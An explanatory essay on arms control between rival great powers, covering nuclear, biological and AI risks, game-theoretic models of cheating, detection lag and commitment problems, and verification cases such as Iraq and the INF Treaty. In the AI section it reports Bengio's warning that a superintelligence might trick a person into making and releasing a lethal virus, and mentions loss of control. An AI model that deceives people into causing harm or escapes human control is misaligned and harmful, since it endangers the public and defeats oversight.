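# How rival great powers coordinate on nuclear, biological and AI dangers

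## What the great powers have to agree on, and the forms agreement takes

A great power is a state strong enough to threaten any other state and to shape the rules other states follow. In security matters, the term now refers mainly to the United States, China and Russia; for most of the Cold War, it referred to the United States and the Soviet Union. These states compete for allies, territory, markets and military advantage. They also hold, or are developing, technologies that could ruin all of them at once. Since the early Cold War, they have sometimes agreed to limit what they build, share or use.

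No treaty now caps the American, Russian or Chinese nuclear arsenals. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian weapons, expired in February 2026, as Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. When the three countries' leaders met in Shenzhen that November, they repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war. But they announced no talks on limits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). On artificial intelligence (AI), Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents.

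Rival powers that neither like nor trust each other have to find a way to keep the few restraints their survival needs while competing over everything else. In *Major Power Rivalry and the Management of Global Threats* (2021), Bruce Jones finds that the powers share an interest only in avoiding catastrophe, and that short of it their interests diverge and they compete. He therefore advises negotiators to assume distrust from the start and to pair every commitment with independent checks.

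His history of disease control shows that rival powers can cooperate without being friendly, and that cooperation does little to make them friendlier. In 1956 the American and Soviet governments arranged for their virologists to work together on a new polio vaccine, which they then tested on millions of Soviet citizens. This work did not prevent the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the nearest the superpowers ever came to nuclear war. In the later 1960s the two countries helped to distribute smallpox vaccine around the world. A shared danger does not guarantee even this limited cooperation. The COVID-19 pandemic struck every major power and, in Jones's account, led them to compete.

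### What arms control means

Arms control is any agreed or tacit restraint between possible enemies on making, testing, holding or using weapons. The idea took shape around 1960. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin wrote the definition that Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) calls the most widely used. They observed that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, reducing the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes.

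Schelling and Halperin's claim that the United States and the Soviet Union had a common interest in military policy was stranger at the time than it now sounds. Jervis recalls in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that anyone who said in the 1950s that the two countries had interests in common risked looking soft on Communism. Even hardened cold warriors could accept that the two sides might negotiate over something, but most people saw military policy as the area of sharpest conflict.

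Arms control differs from disarmament. Henry Kissinger, then an academic strategist, wrote that its aim was to keep the two sides' retaliatory forces in balance, not to eliminate them. *The Future of Arms Control*, an article from the same period, questioned whether it would necessarily reduce the level of armament. Donald Brennan, who edited a collection on the subject in 1961, wrote that a measure should remove more danger than it introduces, which is still a useful test. A government that scraps missiles under a treaty lowers the cost of the arms race and perhaps the chance of an accident, but it exposes itself if the rival cheats. By Brennan's test, it should sign only if the gain in safety outweighs that exposure.

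### Why these technologies endanger their owners

Once both sides have a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of their weapons would survive an attack to devastate the attacker, a government that starts a nuclear war risks its own destruction. Jervis observes that perhaps only one side can win a war, but both can lose it. Fear can also start a war that nobody wants. If striking first gives a large advantage, even a peaceful government has reason to attack once it believes war is likely, because it expects to be attacked if it waits. Its preparations alarm the rival, which then prepares to strike too. Leaders also do not fully control their own forces. In 1962, a local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba against Moscow's wishes, which convinced President Kennedy that he could not let the crisis continue.

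A state that owns an engineered pathogen, a virus or bacterium altered to spread more easily or kill more often, risks infecting its own people. If it releases a contagious one, it has to expect the disease to spread back home, and a laboratory leak would start the outbreak there. Vaccinating the whole population beforehand might help, but rivals would probably notice. Smallpox, which nobody engineered, killed perhaps three hundred million people in the twentieth century by Jones's figures, and in earlier centuries it killed a Russian tsar and an English queen. O'Hanlon, in *A vision and policy agenda for a safer world*, fears a disease that is both highly contagious and highly lethal, and thinks AI might help someone make it. He worries most about malicious groups and individuals, whom the threat of retaliation may not deter.

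Analysts have not settled how frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, endangers its owner. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on the race to build AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In it, Miles Brundage warns that rapid development is leading companies to cut corners and could end in catastrophic accidents, misuse or violent conflict. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, puts more weight on the risk that governments will miscalculate during the long period when none can tell how far its rivals have got. James Fearon doubts that AI will free any nuclear power from the threat of retaliation, but thinks it could put weapons of mass destruction in many more hands. If he is right, the winner of an AI race would still be exposed to its rival's missiles and could face more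 enemies armed with such weapons.

Loss of control is the AI danger with no close nuclear counterpart. An AI system that acts on its own could harm the state that built it without an enemy's involvement, whereas a warhead does nothing until someone launches it. The GCSP opinion piece *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* treats both this and the chance that AI escalates a military crisis as dangers the two countries share. O'Hanlon reports the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's warning that a badly regulated superintelligence, meaning an AI that exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, might trick a human into making and releasing a lethal virus.

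Like nuclear technology, biology and AI are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. Nuclear programmes need large, distinctive plants. As O'Hanlon points out, many biological laboratories and computers are less conspicuous, which makes them much harder to regulate. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre compare AI to electricity because private companies do most of the development and the uses are countless. They consider a ban on all military AI about as workable as a nineteenth-century ban on industry, but think states could still prohibit particular uses. They also think controlling computing hardware might be a way to regulate AI. Compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI systems, comes from physical chips, which governments can restrict more readily than ideas.

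### Five forms of restraint

States have limited weapons at every stage from research to use. Lamberth and Scharre distinguish treaties that keep the underlying technology from spreading, those that ban a weapon but not the technology, and those that let states build a weapon up to a set limit. Other agreements don't limit weapons but address accidents and misunderstandings. The Cuban missile crisis led to the first of these because, as Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* recounts, it showed how much depended on prompt, direct contact between heads of state.

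| Form | What a state has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical cap | Hold no more than an agreed number of a weapon that it may still build | New START, on American and Russian strategic nuclear forces |
| Ban | Give up developing, producing and stockpiling a weapon | The Biological Weapons Convention |
| Denial to third parties | Withhold a weapon, and help in making it, from states that lack it | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
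| Notification and hotlines | Warn the rival of accidents and planned launches, and keep a line open for the purpose | The Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963 |
| Tacit restraint | Hold back for as long as the rival does, with no signed text | American and Soviet restraint in deploying anti-satellite weapons |

States have also written rules for how their forces may use a weapon in war, with less success. Before the First World War, maritime law required a submarine to surface, give warning and take the crew aboard before it sank a merchant ship. Germany tried at first to comply, but found that a surfaced submarine was an easy target for even a lightly armed merchant ship.

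A binding treaty is not obviously stronger than an informal understanding. Lamberth and Scharre find that legal status has had little effect on whether restraint lasts, and that states comply mostly because they fear retaliation in kind. A written text still helps because each side can see what the other takes the limit to be.

### Avoiding a shared disaster and giving up an advantage

Whether a state would gain by breaking an agreement matters more than the agreement's legal form. Arthur Stein's *Coordination and collaboration* (1982) distinguishes two situations that look alike from the outside.

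Sometimes both parties simply want to avoid the same outcome. Two drivers approaching a crossing may each prefer to go first, but neither wants to crash, and a traffic light solves their problem. A driver who runs the red light pays for it at once, through his own act, whether or not anyone punishes him. Stein calls such an arrangement coordination and describes it as self-enforcing. (In ordinary usage, coordination covers every kind of agreement between rivals.)

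In other cases each party would do better by cheating. Suppose that two powers can each build a new weapon or abstain, and that each ranks the results from 4, the best, to 1, the worst:

- it builds and the rival abstains: 4
- both abstain: 3
- both build: 2
- it abstains and the rival builds: 1

In a prisoners' dilemma, each state does better by building, whatever its rival does. If the rival abstains, building yields 4 instead of 3, and if the rival builds, building yields 2 instead of 1. Both therefore build and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would have got if both had abstained. An agreement to abstain doesn't remove the temptation to build, so the parties also need some way to detect cheating and secure compliance, which Stein calls collaboration.

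A nuclear crisis, which fits neither description neatly, resembles the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Both want to avoid a collision, but they disagree about who should yield. Stein notes that they can escape if one gives way or if both accept a second-best result, and that mutual concession again requires assurance against cheating. A hotline can help leaders avoid a collision that neither intends, but it does not settle who backs down.

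American and Soviet negotiators faced both problems in the same few years, during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Special working groups under the two delegations discussed nuclear accidents, and the governments signed an agreement on 30 September 1971 that came into force the same day. According to PNND, a network of parliamentarians, each side promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, to notify the other immediately if an unexplained incident might lead to a nuclear detonation, and to announce missile launches that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction. Neither side had to give up any weapons, and a government that kept silent about its own stray missile would have risked retaliation for an attack it never ordered.

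The talks went differently on MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at its own target. By 1970 the United States had them ready to deploy and the Soviet Union had not begun testing. Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) quotes the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. Dobrynin recalled that Kissinger, by then President Nixon's national security adviser, joked that the Soviets were very smart to suggest banning something that only the Americans had. Washington did offer a ban, but Moscow rejected the conditions, which included inspections of Soviet air-defence sites and the dismantling of early-warning radars. The SALT I accords of 1972 did not limit MIRVs.

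Kissinger later gave his own reasons in a 1983 Time essay, *A New Approach to Arms Control*. He wrote that the Soviets were adding missiles quickly and that MIRVs were the only funded American offensive programme that could offset them. He also doubted that Soviet warheads would soon be accurate enough to threaten American missiles, and said that Moscow had ignored hints about a ban. Michael Krepon, a historian of arms control, argued in Arms Control Wonk (2016) that the obstacle was the White House's desire for freedom of action, not verification. He wrote that monitors could have policed a ban on further flight tests without on-site inspections, and that an official advisory committee told the administration so. Kissinger and Dobrynin both had reputations to defend, but their accounts agree on the main point, that the United States did not want to give up its lead.

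The lead did not last. A Wilson Center working paper concludes that Nixon and Kissinger misjudged how fast the Soviet programme would move and gave Moscow the chance to overtake. MIRVs also made striking first more attractive. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in fixed silos and every warhead destroys its target. With one warhead per missile, an attacker must fire all 100 to destroy the other side's 100. With five warheads per missile, the attacker needs to fire only 20 and keeps 80 in reserve. In 1979 Kissinger told the Senate that both countries would have been better off if they had been able to avoid MIRVs.

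States do sometimes give up an advantage, and SALT I itself severely limited defences against ballistic missiles. But Arms Control Wonk notes that the Pentagon was passionate about MIRVs and lukewarm about missile defence, so limiting defences was a smaller sacrifice than limiting MIRVs would have been. This fits the broader pattern that Lamberth and Scharre describe. States have mostly renounced chemical weapons but kept the far more horrible nuclear ones, because nuclear weapons are worth more to them. Armed forces may also find a weapon easier to give up before they have come to rely on it.

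Analysts disagree about how far rivals must settle their quarrels before agreeing on controls. O'Hanlon argues that controls on AI and microbiology can work only if the major powers share a purpose, so he would settle territorial disputes first. Jones would negotiate without first reducing the distrust. The 1971 accident agreement supports Jones when the aim is to avoid a disaster that both sides fear. Jervis's evidence supports O'Hanlon when limits require a state to give up something it values. Writing as the Cold War was ending, Jervis saw unprecedented progress in arms control and credited it less to new technology or clever negotiating than to Mikhail Gorbachev's changes inside the Soviet Union.

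## Why rivals agree to limits, and when such bargains break

Schelling and Halperin's case for arms control, in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), depends on the interests that enemies share. Even experienced people could misunderstand this idea. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling recalls a visit from a former British defence minister who was writing about disarmament. The visitor had long known that conflict and common interest could coexist, but had assumed they could be separated, as if governments could fight over some matters and cooperate on others. Governments usually can't separate them when it comes to weapons, because the missile that protects one country is often the one its rival most wants to limit.

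In a Cold War essay reprinted in Dædalus, Schelling (2005) argued that collaborating with a potential enemy on military matters was in Americans' own interest, because their defence programmes could not guarantee their security from a major thermonuclear war.

A shared fear gives both governments a reason to negotiate, but they still have to agree on terms, and each has to believe the other will keep them.

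### Agreeing on the terms

Stein sorted agreements into those that solve a coordination problem and those that have to restrain cheating. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objects that nearly every negotiation involves both problems, one after the other. Governments first choose among many possible treaties, which they rank differently, and then have to hold each other to the one they chose.

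An agreement that governments expect to last is easier to enforce but can be harder to reach. A government that expects a cap to bind it for thirty years has more to lose by cheating, but it also has more to gain by holding out for a better cap. Fearon suggests that this incentive to hold out may explain the early Cold War arms competition better than theories based only on cheating.

Bargains can also fail because governments hide what they know. War is destructive, so two rational governments should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that they fail partly because each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that it has reason to misstate. Before the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan, Japanese leaders had excellent intelligence on Russian forces in north-east Asia and knew how well their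 own reformed army could fight. The Tsar and his advisers believed that Japan would not dare to attack, and made no real concessions. Japan could not correct them, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining the war plan would have helped Russia defeat it. Arms negotiators face the same problem whenever an inspection that would prove a government's claim about its forces would also expose those forces.

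But better information does not always produce a deal. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points to Britain in the 1930s, which made concessions while unsure how much Hitler wanted. As British leaders grew surer, they concluded that nothing they were willing to give would satisfy him. A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way to accommodate Hitler if Hitler really meant to annex land in the East.

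### How fear of retaliation can sustain a limit

In a prisoners' dilemma, two powers that chose only once whether to keep to an agreed limit would both break it. Powers that face this choice year after year can do better, because each can respond later if the other breaks the limit. In Fearon's example, each side may leave the other's spy satellites alone because it would otherwise lose its own.

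Whether the threat is enough depends on how long cheating can stay hidden. Let T be a government's payoff in a period when it cheats and its rival complies, R its payoff when both comply, and P its payoff when both arm. Let d be the weight it gives a payoff next period relative to the same payoff now, so if d = 0.9, the later payoff counts nine-tenths as much. Suppose the rival discovers the cheating after k periods and then arms permanently.

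A government that complies for ever collects R in every period, worth R/(1 − d) in all. A cheat collects T for k periods and P in every period after that, worth [T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k]/(1 − d). Compliance pays if the first sum is at least as large as the second, which reduces to:

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The top of the fraction is what the cheat gains in each period before discovery. The bottom is how far its payoff falls afterwards.

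In a simple example, a state receives 3 per period while both sides comply (R), 5 while it cheats undetected (T), and 1 after its cheating is detected and the agreement ends (P). It discounts future payoffs by a factor of 0.9 per period (d). Complying is worth more than cheating if d^k, where k is the number of periods before detection, is greater than (T − R)/(T − P), which is 0.50 here. With a detection lag of six periods, d^k is 0.53, and complying is worth 30 in total, compared with 28.7 for cheating. With a lag of seven periods, d^k falls to 0.48, cheating is worth 30.9, and the agreement fails.

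A more tempting weapon leaves much less time:

| Payoff from cheating alone (T) | Value that d^k has to reach | Longest lag at which compliance pays |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 10 periods |
| 5 | 0.50 | 6 periods |
| 9 | 0.75 | 2 periods |

Monitors who need three periods to find a violation are therefore fast enough for the first two weapons but too slow for the third. Impatience also shortens the longest tolerable lag, which falls from six periods to three if d drops from 0.9 to 0.8 while T stays at 5. This makes a leader who cares mainly about surviving the next year a worse partner than one who plans for a decade.

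The calculation rests on several assumptions that real governments rarely meet in full. The first is that neither side knows which round will be the last, since it could cheat in that round without fear of retaliation. The second is that the victim recognises cheating when it happens. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, treats this ability to tell cooperation from defection as a separate condition of reciprocity. It matters because a false alarm would start the same permanent arms race as a real violation. The third is that the threat to arm for good is believable. Carrying it out would leave the victim with 1 a period when a new agreement would bring 3, so a cheat might reasonably hope for a second chance.

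Above all, a state that discovers it has been cheated must still be able to retaliate. Fearon imagines two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than risk an open duel. Repeated dealings cannot deter either from shooting, however much they value the future, because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, raise the same problem for promises by a state that gains an overwhelming lead through AI.

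States resemble the gunslingers when striking first gives a large military advantage. Suppose that states A and B dispute a prize worth 1 and that each would lose 0.15 by fighting. A wins with probability 0.6 if it strikes first and 0.4 if B does. A will keep the peace if a settlement gives it at least 0.45 (0.6 minus the 0.15 lost by fighting), and B will if A gets no more than 0.55, so any share for A between those figures prevents war. If A's probability of winning is instead 0.7 when it strikes first and 0.3 when B does, A needs at least 0.55 but B will let it have at most 0.45, so no division of the prize would keep both from attacking.

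Agreement becomes possible again if war would be more destructive. If war would do each side damage worth 0.6, A would settle for anything above 0.1 and B would accept A taking as much as 0.9, even with the larger advantage from striking first. Nuclear forces that can survive an attack have this effect. May (1996) concludes in *Rivalries Between Nuclear Power Projectors* that a two-sided nuclear war would be ruinous enough to cancel any advantage from winning it. He expects the major nuclear powers to keep competing abroad while avoiding war with each other, but he thinks deterrence is less likely to be stable between nuclear powers that are vulnerable to conventional attack from each other.

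Fearon doubts that the extreme case, in which somebody will always attack, has often occurred. European leaders in July 1914 overestimated the benefits of striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same military technology until then. He thinks it more likely that the advantage of striking first narrows the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes other disputes harder to settle.

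### The commitment problem

Detecting violations doesn't help against a government that will soon be strong enough to break its promise openly. A commitment problem arises when two sides would both prefer a bargain to a fight, but one will later be able, and tempted, to break it. The other foresees this and refuses the bargain. This can happen even if neither side misunderstands the other or is especially greedy.

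A small example shows how this can lead to war. Two states, one rising and one declining, divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. A war now would settle who gets the prize in both periods, and each side would lose 0.1 a period from the fighting. The declining state would win with probability 0.7 and the rising state with probability 0.3. The declining state can therefore expect 2 × 0.7 − 2 × 0.1 = 1.2 from fighting now.

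Suppose the rising state's chance of winning a war will climb to 0.8 in the second period. To avoid war now, it can offer the declining state at most the whole first prize, worth 1. In the second period, the declining state could expect only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from a war, and the rising state, which will set the terms by then, need offer no more than that. The declining state can therefore get at most 1.1 by waiting, which is less than it expects from fighting now, so it fights.

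If the rising state's chance of winning will climb only to 0.6, the declining state could expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 from a war in the second period. Waiting can then yield 1.3, and peace holds. If the chance will climb to 0.7, the declining state does equally well by fighting now or waiting.

Both governments can foresee that war in the first case would be wasteful. It leaves the declining state with 1.2 and the rising state with 0.4, when two full prizes were available. If the rising state could promise the declining state all of the first prize and 0.3 of the second, the declining state would get 1.3 and the rising state 0.7, which is better for both. But when the second period came, the rising state would gain by offering only 0.1, and nobody could stop it.

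The result depends on who sets the later terms. In Fearon's model, as in the example, the rising state makes the demands. In Powell's version the declining state makes the offers, so it would have to give its stronger rival only the 0.7 that the rival could expect from fighting, and would keep 0.3. Peace would hold if the rising state's chance of winning rose to 0.8, and would break only if that chance passed 0.9. A declining power that will keep a real say in future negotiations therefore has less reason to fight today.

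Powell finds the same mechanism in several kinds of conflict. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds what the two sides would gain by avoiding a fight. A rising state can compensate its rival for a slow shift by making concessions along the way, but a fast shift leaves too little time to do so. Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power, when a government expects to lose less by attacking to remove a threat than by arming indefinitely to deter it. A limit that reduced the spending needed for deterrence would weaken that motive.

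The fears that preceded the First World War fit the model fairly well. German leaders in 1914 believed that Russian military power was growing dangerously. A stronger Russia might never have attacked, since war would still have been damaging, but it could have pressed harder in the Balkans, where Austria-Hungary feared for its own stability. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth making, because Austria would have had to give way once Russia was stronger. He does not claim that this fear alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and the fear made them more willing to risk that it would not.

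Sometimes a concession itself shifts the balance of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to help defend Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because it expected him to use the stronger position to demand more, and the Winter War followed. Arms negotiators can face a similar problem, since a government that scraps the weapon that gives it bargaining power must consider what its rival will demand in the next round.

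Fearon argues that this problem can be solved when the rising state can give up part of its new strength. European powers that gained territory in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries often let their rivals take compensating gains, which reduced the rivals' reason to attack. Arms control could have a similar effect by slowing a build-up or giving the lagging side time to catch up. But a state has to accept the limit before it gains its lead, when it can still hope to enjoy that lead in full. That hope can be strong, as it was when the United States refused to trade away MIRVs in 1970.

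### When the rival gains more

A government may also reject a deal that would benefit it because its rival would benefit more. Joseph Grieco raised this objection in 1988 against theorists who treated cheating as the main obstacle to cooperation. He argued that states have to ask who will gain more because no higher authority protects them, and today's partner may use its larger gains against them later.

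Suppose a limit would be worth 3 to one government and 5 to its rival. The first government accepts if it considers only its own gain. If it subtracts half the gap between the two gains, it still values the deal at 2 and accepts. If it subtracts twice the gap, it values the deal at −1 and refuses, even if it trusts the rival completely and can inspect everything.

One reply is that states can change the terms. Fearon points out that they can write almost any treaty in many ways, and can usually link it to other issues or add a payment. If the rival in the example hands over 1 in this way, both sides gain 4 and the objection disappears. The states are then arguing over terms rather than relative gains, a dispute that may be long and bitter but can be resolved.

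The other reply is that a rival's larger gain is alarming mainly when the rival can use it to coerce or conquer. If two countries can each destroy the other after absorbing an attack, a few dozen extra missiles should change little. Charles Glaser, who worked from the same realist premises as Grieco, argued in the 1990s that those premises, correctly understood, predict cooperation in some circumstances.

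The objection still largely holds for rivals that could defeat each other without nuclear weapons. May mentions India and Pakistan, whose conventional forces are badly mismatched. The objection also describes how governments sometimes behave even when their deterrents are secure. Kissinger defended MIRVs on the grounds that they offset a Soviet lead in the number of missiles, though each country could already have devastated the other. A theory that leaders should ignore such gaps may therefore be sound advice but a poor guide to what they will do.

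### What a good compliance record proves

States seem to keep their agreements more often than these obstacles would suggest. By the mid-1990s a group of lawyers and political scientists had found that compliance with international agreements was generally good, although states rarely used punishment to enforce them. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, two of the group's leading members, thought that governments seldom set out to cheat. They attributed most breaches to unclear treaty language, weak administration, or social and economic changes that governments could not control. They therefore recommended better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness.

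Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept the finding but dispute the lesson drawn from it. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She compares their concerts with those in a district that made no cuts and hears few mistakes in either. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras that practiced less may have chosen easier music, playing Haydn instead of Mahler. Governments also choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect the parties to break.

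The important measure of a treaty is therefore its depth of cooperation, which Downs and colleagues define as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. If two powers agree on a cap of 2,000 missiles when each had planned to build 1,500, both will comply without giving anything up.

Deeper agreements need more enforcement. In Downs and colleagues' model, two countries would each charge a tariff of 100 per cent without a treaty, and each weights the next period at 0.95. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent holds if the victim of cheating suspends cooperation for two periods. As the cuts grow, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. Even a threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. These figures depend on one set of assumptions about trade and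 cannot be applied to missiles, but the detection-lag condition also implies that deeper agreements need more enforcement, because a larger T requires quicker discovery.

Chayes and Chayes distrusted punishment because retaliation can start a long series of counter-retaliations, and the retaliating government may later need the violator's support. They also thought openness could deter cheating without sanctions, because a government that expects to be discovered expects to gain less from cheating. In arms control, this argument is persuasive when discovery would force a government to abandon its programme, but less so when the government has already deployed the weapon and may not care about being discovered.

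A shallow agreement can also be worth having. Downs and colleagues see nothing wrong with modest treaties, whose benefits may even be large. The 1971 accident agreement, which required neither superpower to give up a weapon, is an example. *Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons 1998) reviews a growing body of work in which scholars argue that international law and institutions matter.

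A treaty may still be useful when states violate it. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, accepts that the Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons on a large scale. He still thinks the ban probably reduced the weapons' influence on world affairs, partly because scientists could not admit to working on them, though he concedes that nobody can know what states would have done without it. Downs and colleagues face the same difficulty when they measure a treaty's depth, and suggest comparing the treaty with conditions at the time of signing or with the trend before it. Both methods are crude, but without such a comparison a compliance rate is very weak evidence. Their warning applies most to anyone who cites compliance with easy treaties as evidence that deep cuts would need no enforcement.

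### Four conditions for a lasting limit

The theory predicts that limits between rivals will last when war would ruin both, when each can detect the other's cheating in time, when the balance of power shifts slowly, and when cheating would gain little. These are tendencies, and individual cases can go either way. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining a particular war is close to explaining why a coin came up heads. The conditions for lasting limits can also partly substitute for one another. For example, governments can tolerate slow detection of a weapon that hardly anyone wants, but they need very fast detection of one that could decide a war.

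1. Mutual vulnerability. Each government expects to suffer unacceptable damage in a war, even if it strikes first. Limits should weaken when one side believes that it is about to escape retaliation.
2. Timely detection. Each side can discover cheating while it is still able to respond, and before the cheat has gained more than it stands to lose. When two activities are equally tempting, governments should break limits on the hidden one more often than limits on the visible one.
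3. A slow or small shift in power. Neither side expects the other to become so much stronger, so quickly, that it could tear up the terms. Agreement should be hardest to reach when a new technology promises one side a large and sudden lead.
4. Little gain from cheating. The forbidden weapon would add little to what each side can already do. Trager thinks this made the bans on chemical and biological weapons easier to agree. A strict limit on a weapon that both sides prized, kept for decades, would count against this prediction unless detection was very fast.

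## How rivals check each other, and what checking costs

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. A full system has five steps, though many agreements leave some out, and each step can fail.

1. Declaration. Each state reports the weapons, stocks or factories that the agreement covers, and may leave some out. For years after the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq concealed parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological one. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, recount that outsiders learned of them only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute.
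2. Observation. The other party watches from outside, using spies, press reports and national technical means, which are satellites and other remote sensors that work without entering the rival's territory. These miss activity that is hidden, or that looks the same as something permitted.
3. Inspection. Inspectors visit the sites. The host may refuse them entry, or wait until they have gone. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a state can change a weapon's software far faster than it can build another missile.
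4. Judgement. Governments decide whether the evidence amounts to a violation. In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. Iraq was so good at hiding things that they did not expect to find direct evidence.
5. Response. The injured party arms, imposes sanctions or attacks, if it acts at all. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), whose paper is sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington usually avoids confronting violators because it wants to protect the negotiating process.

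### When inspection reveals too much

More inspection could fix many of these failures. A state that let inspectors go anywhere, at any time, could hide very little, and the inspections would cost far less than an arms race. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse because inspection good enough to prove compliance may also show a rival how to attack. They call this the transparency-security trade-off.

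In one model, a state may secretly arm while a rival watches it. The rival offers concessions in return for restraint, and can attack or arm itself if it detects cheating. A deal requires monitoring that is good enough to deter cheating but does not reveal so much that the rival would rather attack than keep the deal.

A simplified version with invented figures shows how the two can conflict. Suppose a state gains g if its cheating goes undetected and loses l if its rival catches it. If p is the chance of detection, cheating does not pay when:

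p ≥ g/(g + l)

If g and l are both 3, the chance of detection has to be at least 0.5. If the weapon is more tempting and g rises to 9, the chance has to be at least 0.75.

The second requirement limits how much inspection is possible. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 10 to the two states together, and the inspected state could get 4 by expelling the inspectors and arming. It needs at least 4 to stay in, which leaves at most 6 for the inspecting state. If the inspecting state learns enough from inspections to get more than 6 by attacking, no division of the 10 will satisfy both.

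| Monitoring | Chance of detecting cheating | What the inspecting state could get by attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 0.3 | 4 |
| Visits to declared sites | 0.6 | 5 |
| Visits anywhere, at any time | 0.9 | 7 |

Visits to declared sites are safe, and they are enough for the less tempting weapon. For the more tempting one, inspectors would have to be free to visit any site to detect cheating reliably, and that access would make an attack worth 7. The two states therefore arm, although both would be better off with a deal.

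If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the model would always allow a deal, however tempting the weapon. With perfect monitoring, the watching state could respond to cheating at least as well as if it had signed nothing. This is more hopeful than the earlier theory, in which a strong temptation can defeat an agreement by itself. But Coe and Vaynman assume that a state can make only modest progress between inspections, which is more plausible for shipbuilding than for software.

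The severity of the trade-off depends on what inspectors must see and what else is kept at the same site. Plants that make the uranium or plutonium for a bomb are large and few. Turning that material into a weapon takes little space and could happen on many military bases, so a ban on this later stage would need much more intrusive inspections. The size of the permitted force also matters. A cap of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a cap of zero, because one hidden warhead changes less. Weisiger adds in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that monitoring is harder to combine with security when forces are small. An inspector who learns where ten missiles are may have found most of a small arsenal.

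### Iraq, warships and missiles

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute the obstruction to Saddam's fear for his own survival. The United States was secretly helping his opponents to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

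The sites that inspectors most needed to see were also the ones that protected Saddam Hussein. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but touring them would have exposed his security arrangements. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and guarding him. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved such sites, and in captured recordings his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior Americans took the obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons.

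Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have opened up and the war would not have happened. The recordings support the first claim well. The second is less certain, since it assumes that Washington wanted Saddam gone mainly because of his weapons and would have left him in power once satisfied about them.

In principle, an international inspectorate that reported only whether a state was complying would avoid the problem. This works only if the inspected state believes that the inspectors are impartial and that no rival has infiltrated them, and Saddam had reason to doubt this.

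Between the world wars the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and Britain's Admiralty expected to hear of a new one "from one source or another". The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 therefore needed no inspectors. Aircraft factories and conscripts could switch quickly from civilian to military use, so limits on air forces and armies would have required inspection. Allied supervision of Germany after 1918 had shown that inspection could work. France insisted on it, but Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have seen how far its stocks of war material had run down, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. American officials worried about what Japan would learn from inspections about their defences in the Philippines.

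The superpowers met the same obstacle when they negotiated over intermediate-range missiles, whose launchers could evade satellites by moving at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept this either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into sensitive factories. In the second round, the United States proposed access to a single production site and designed a sensor that could identify banned missiles leaving the plant without revealing the details of other missiles. Both governments signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987.

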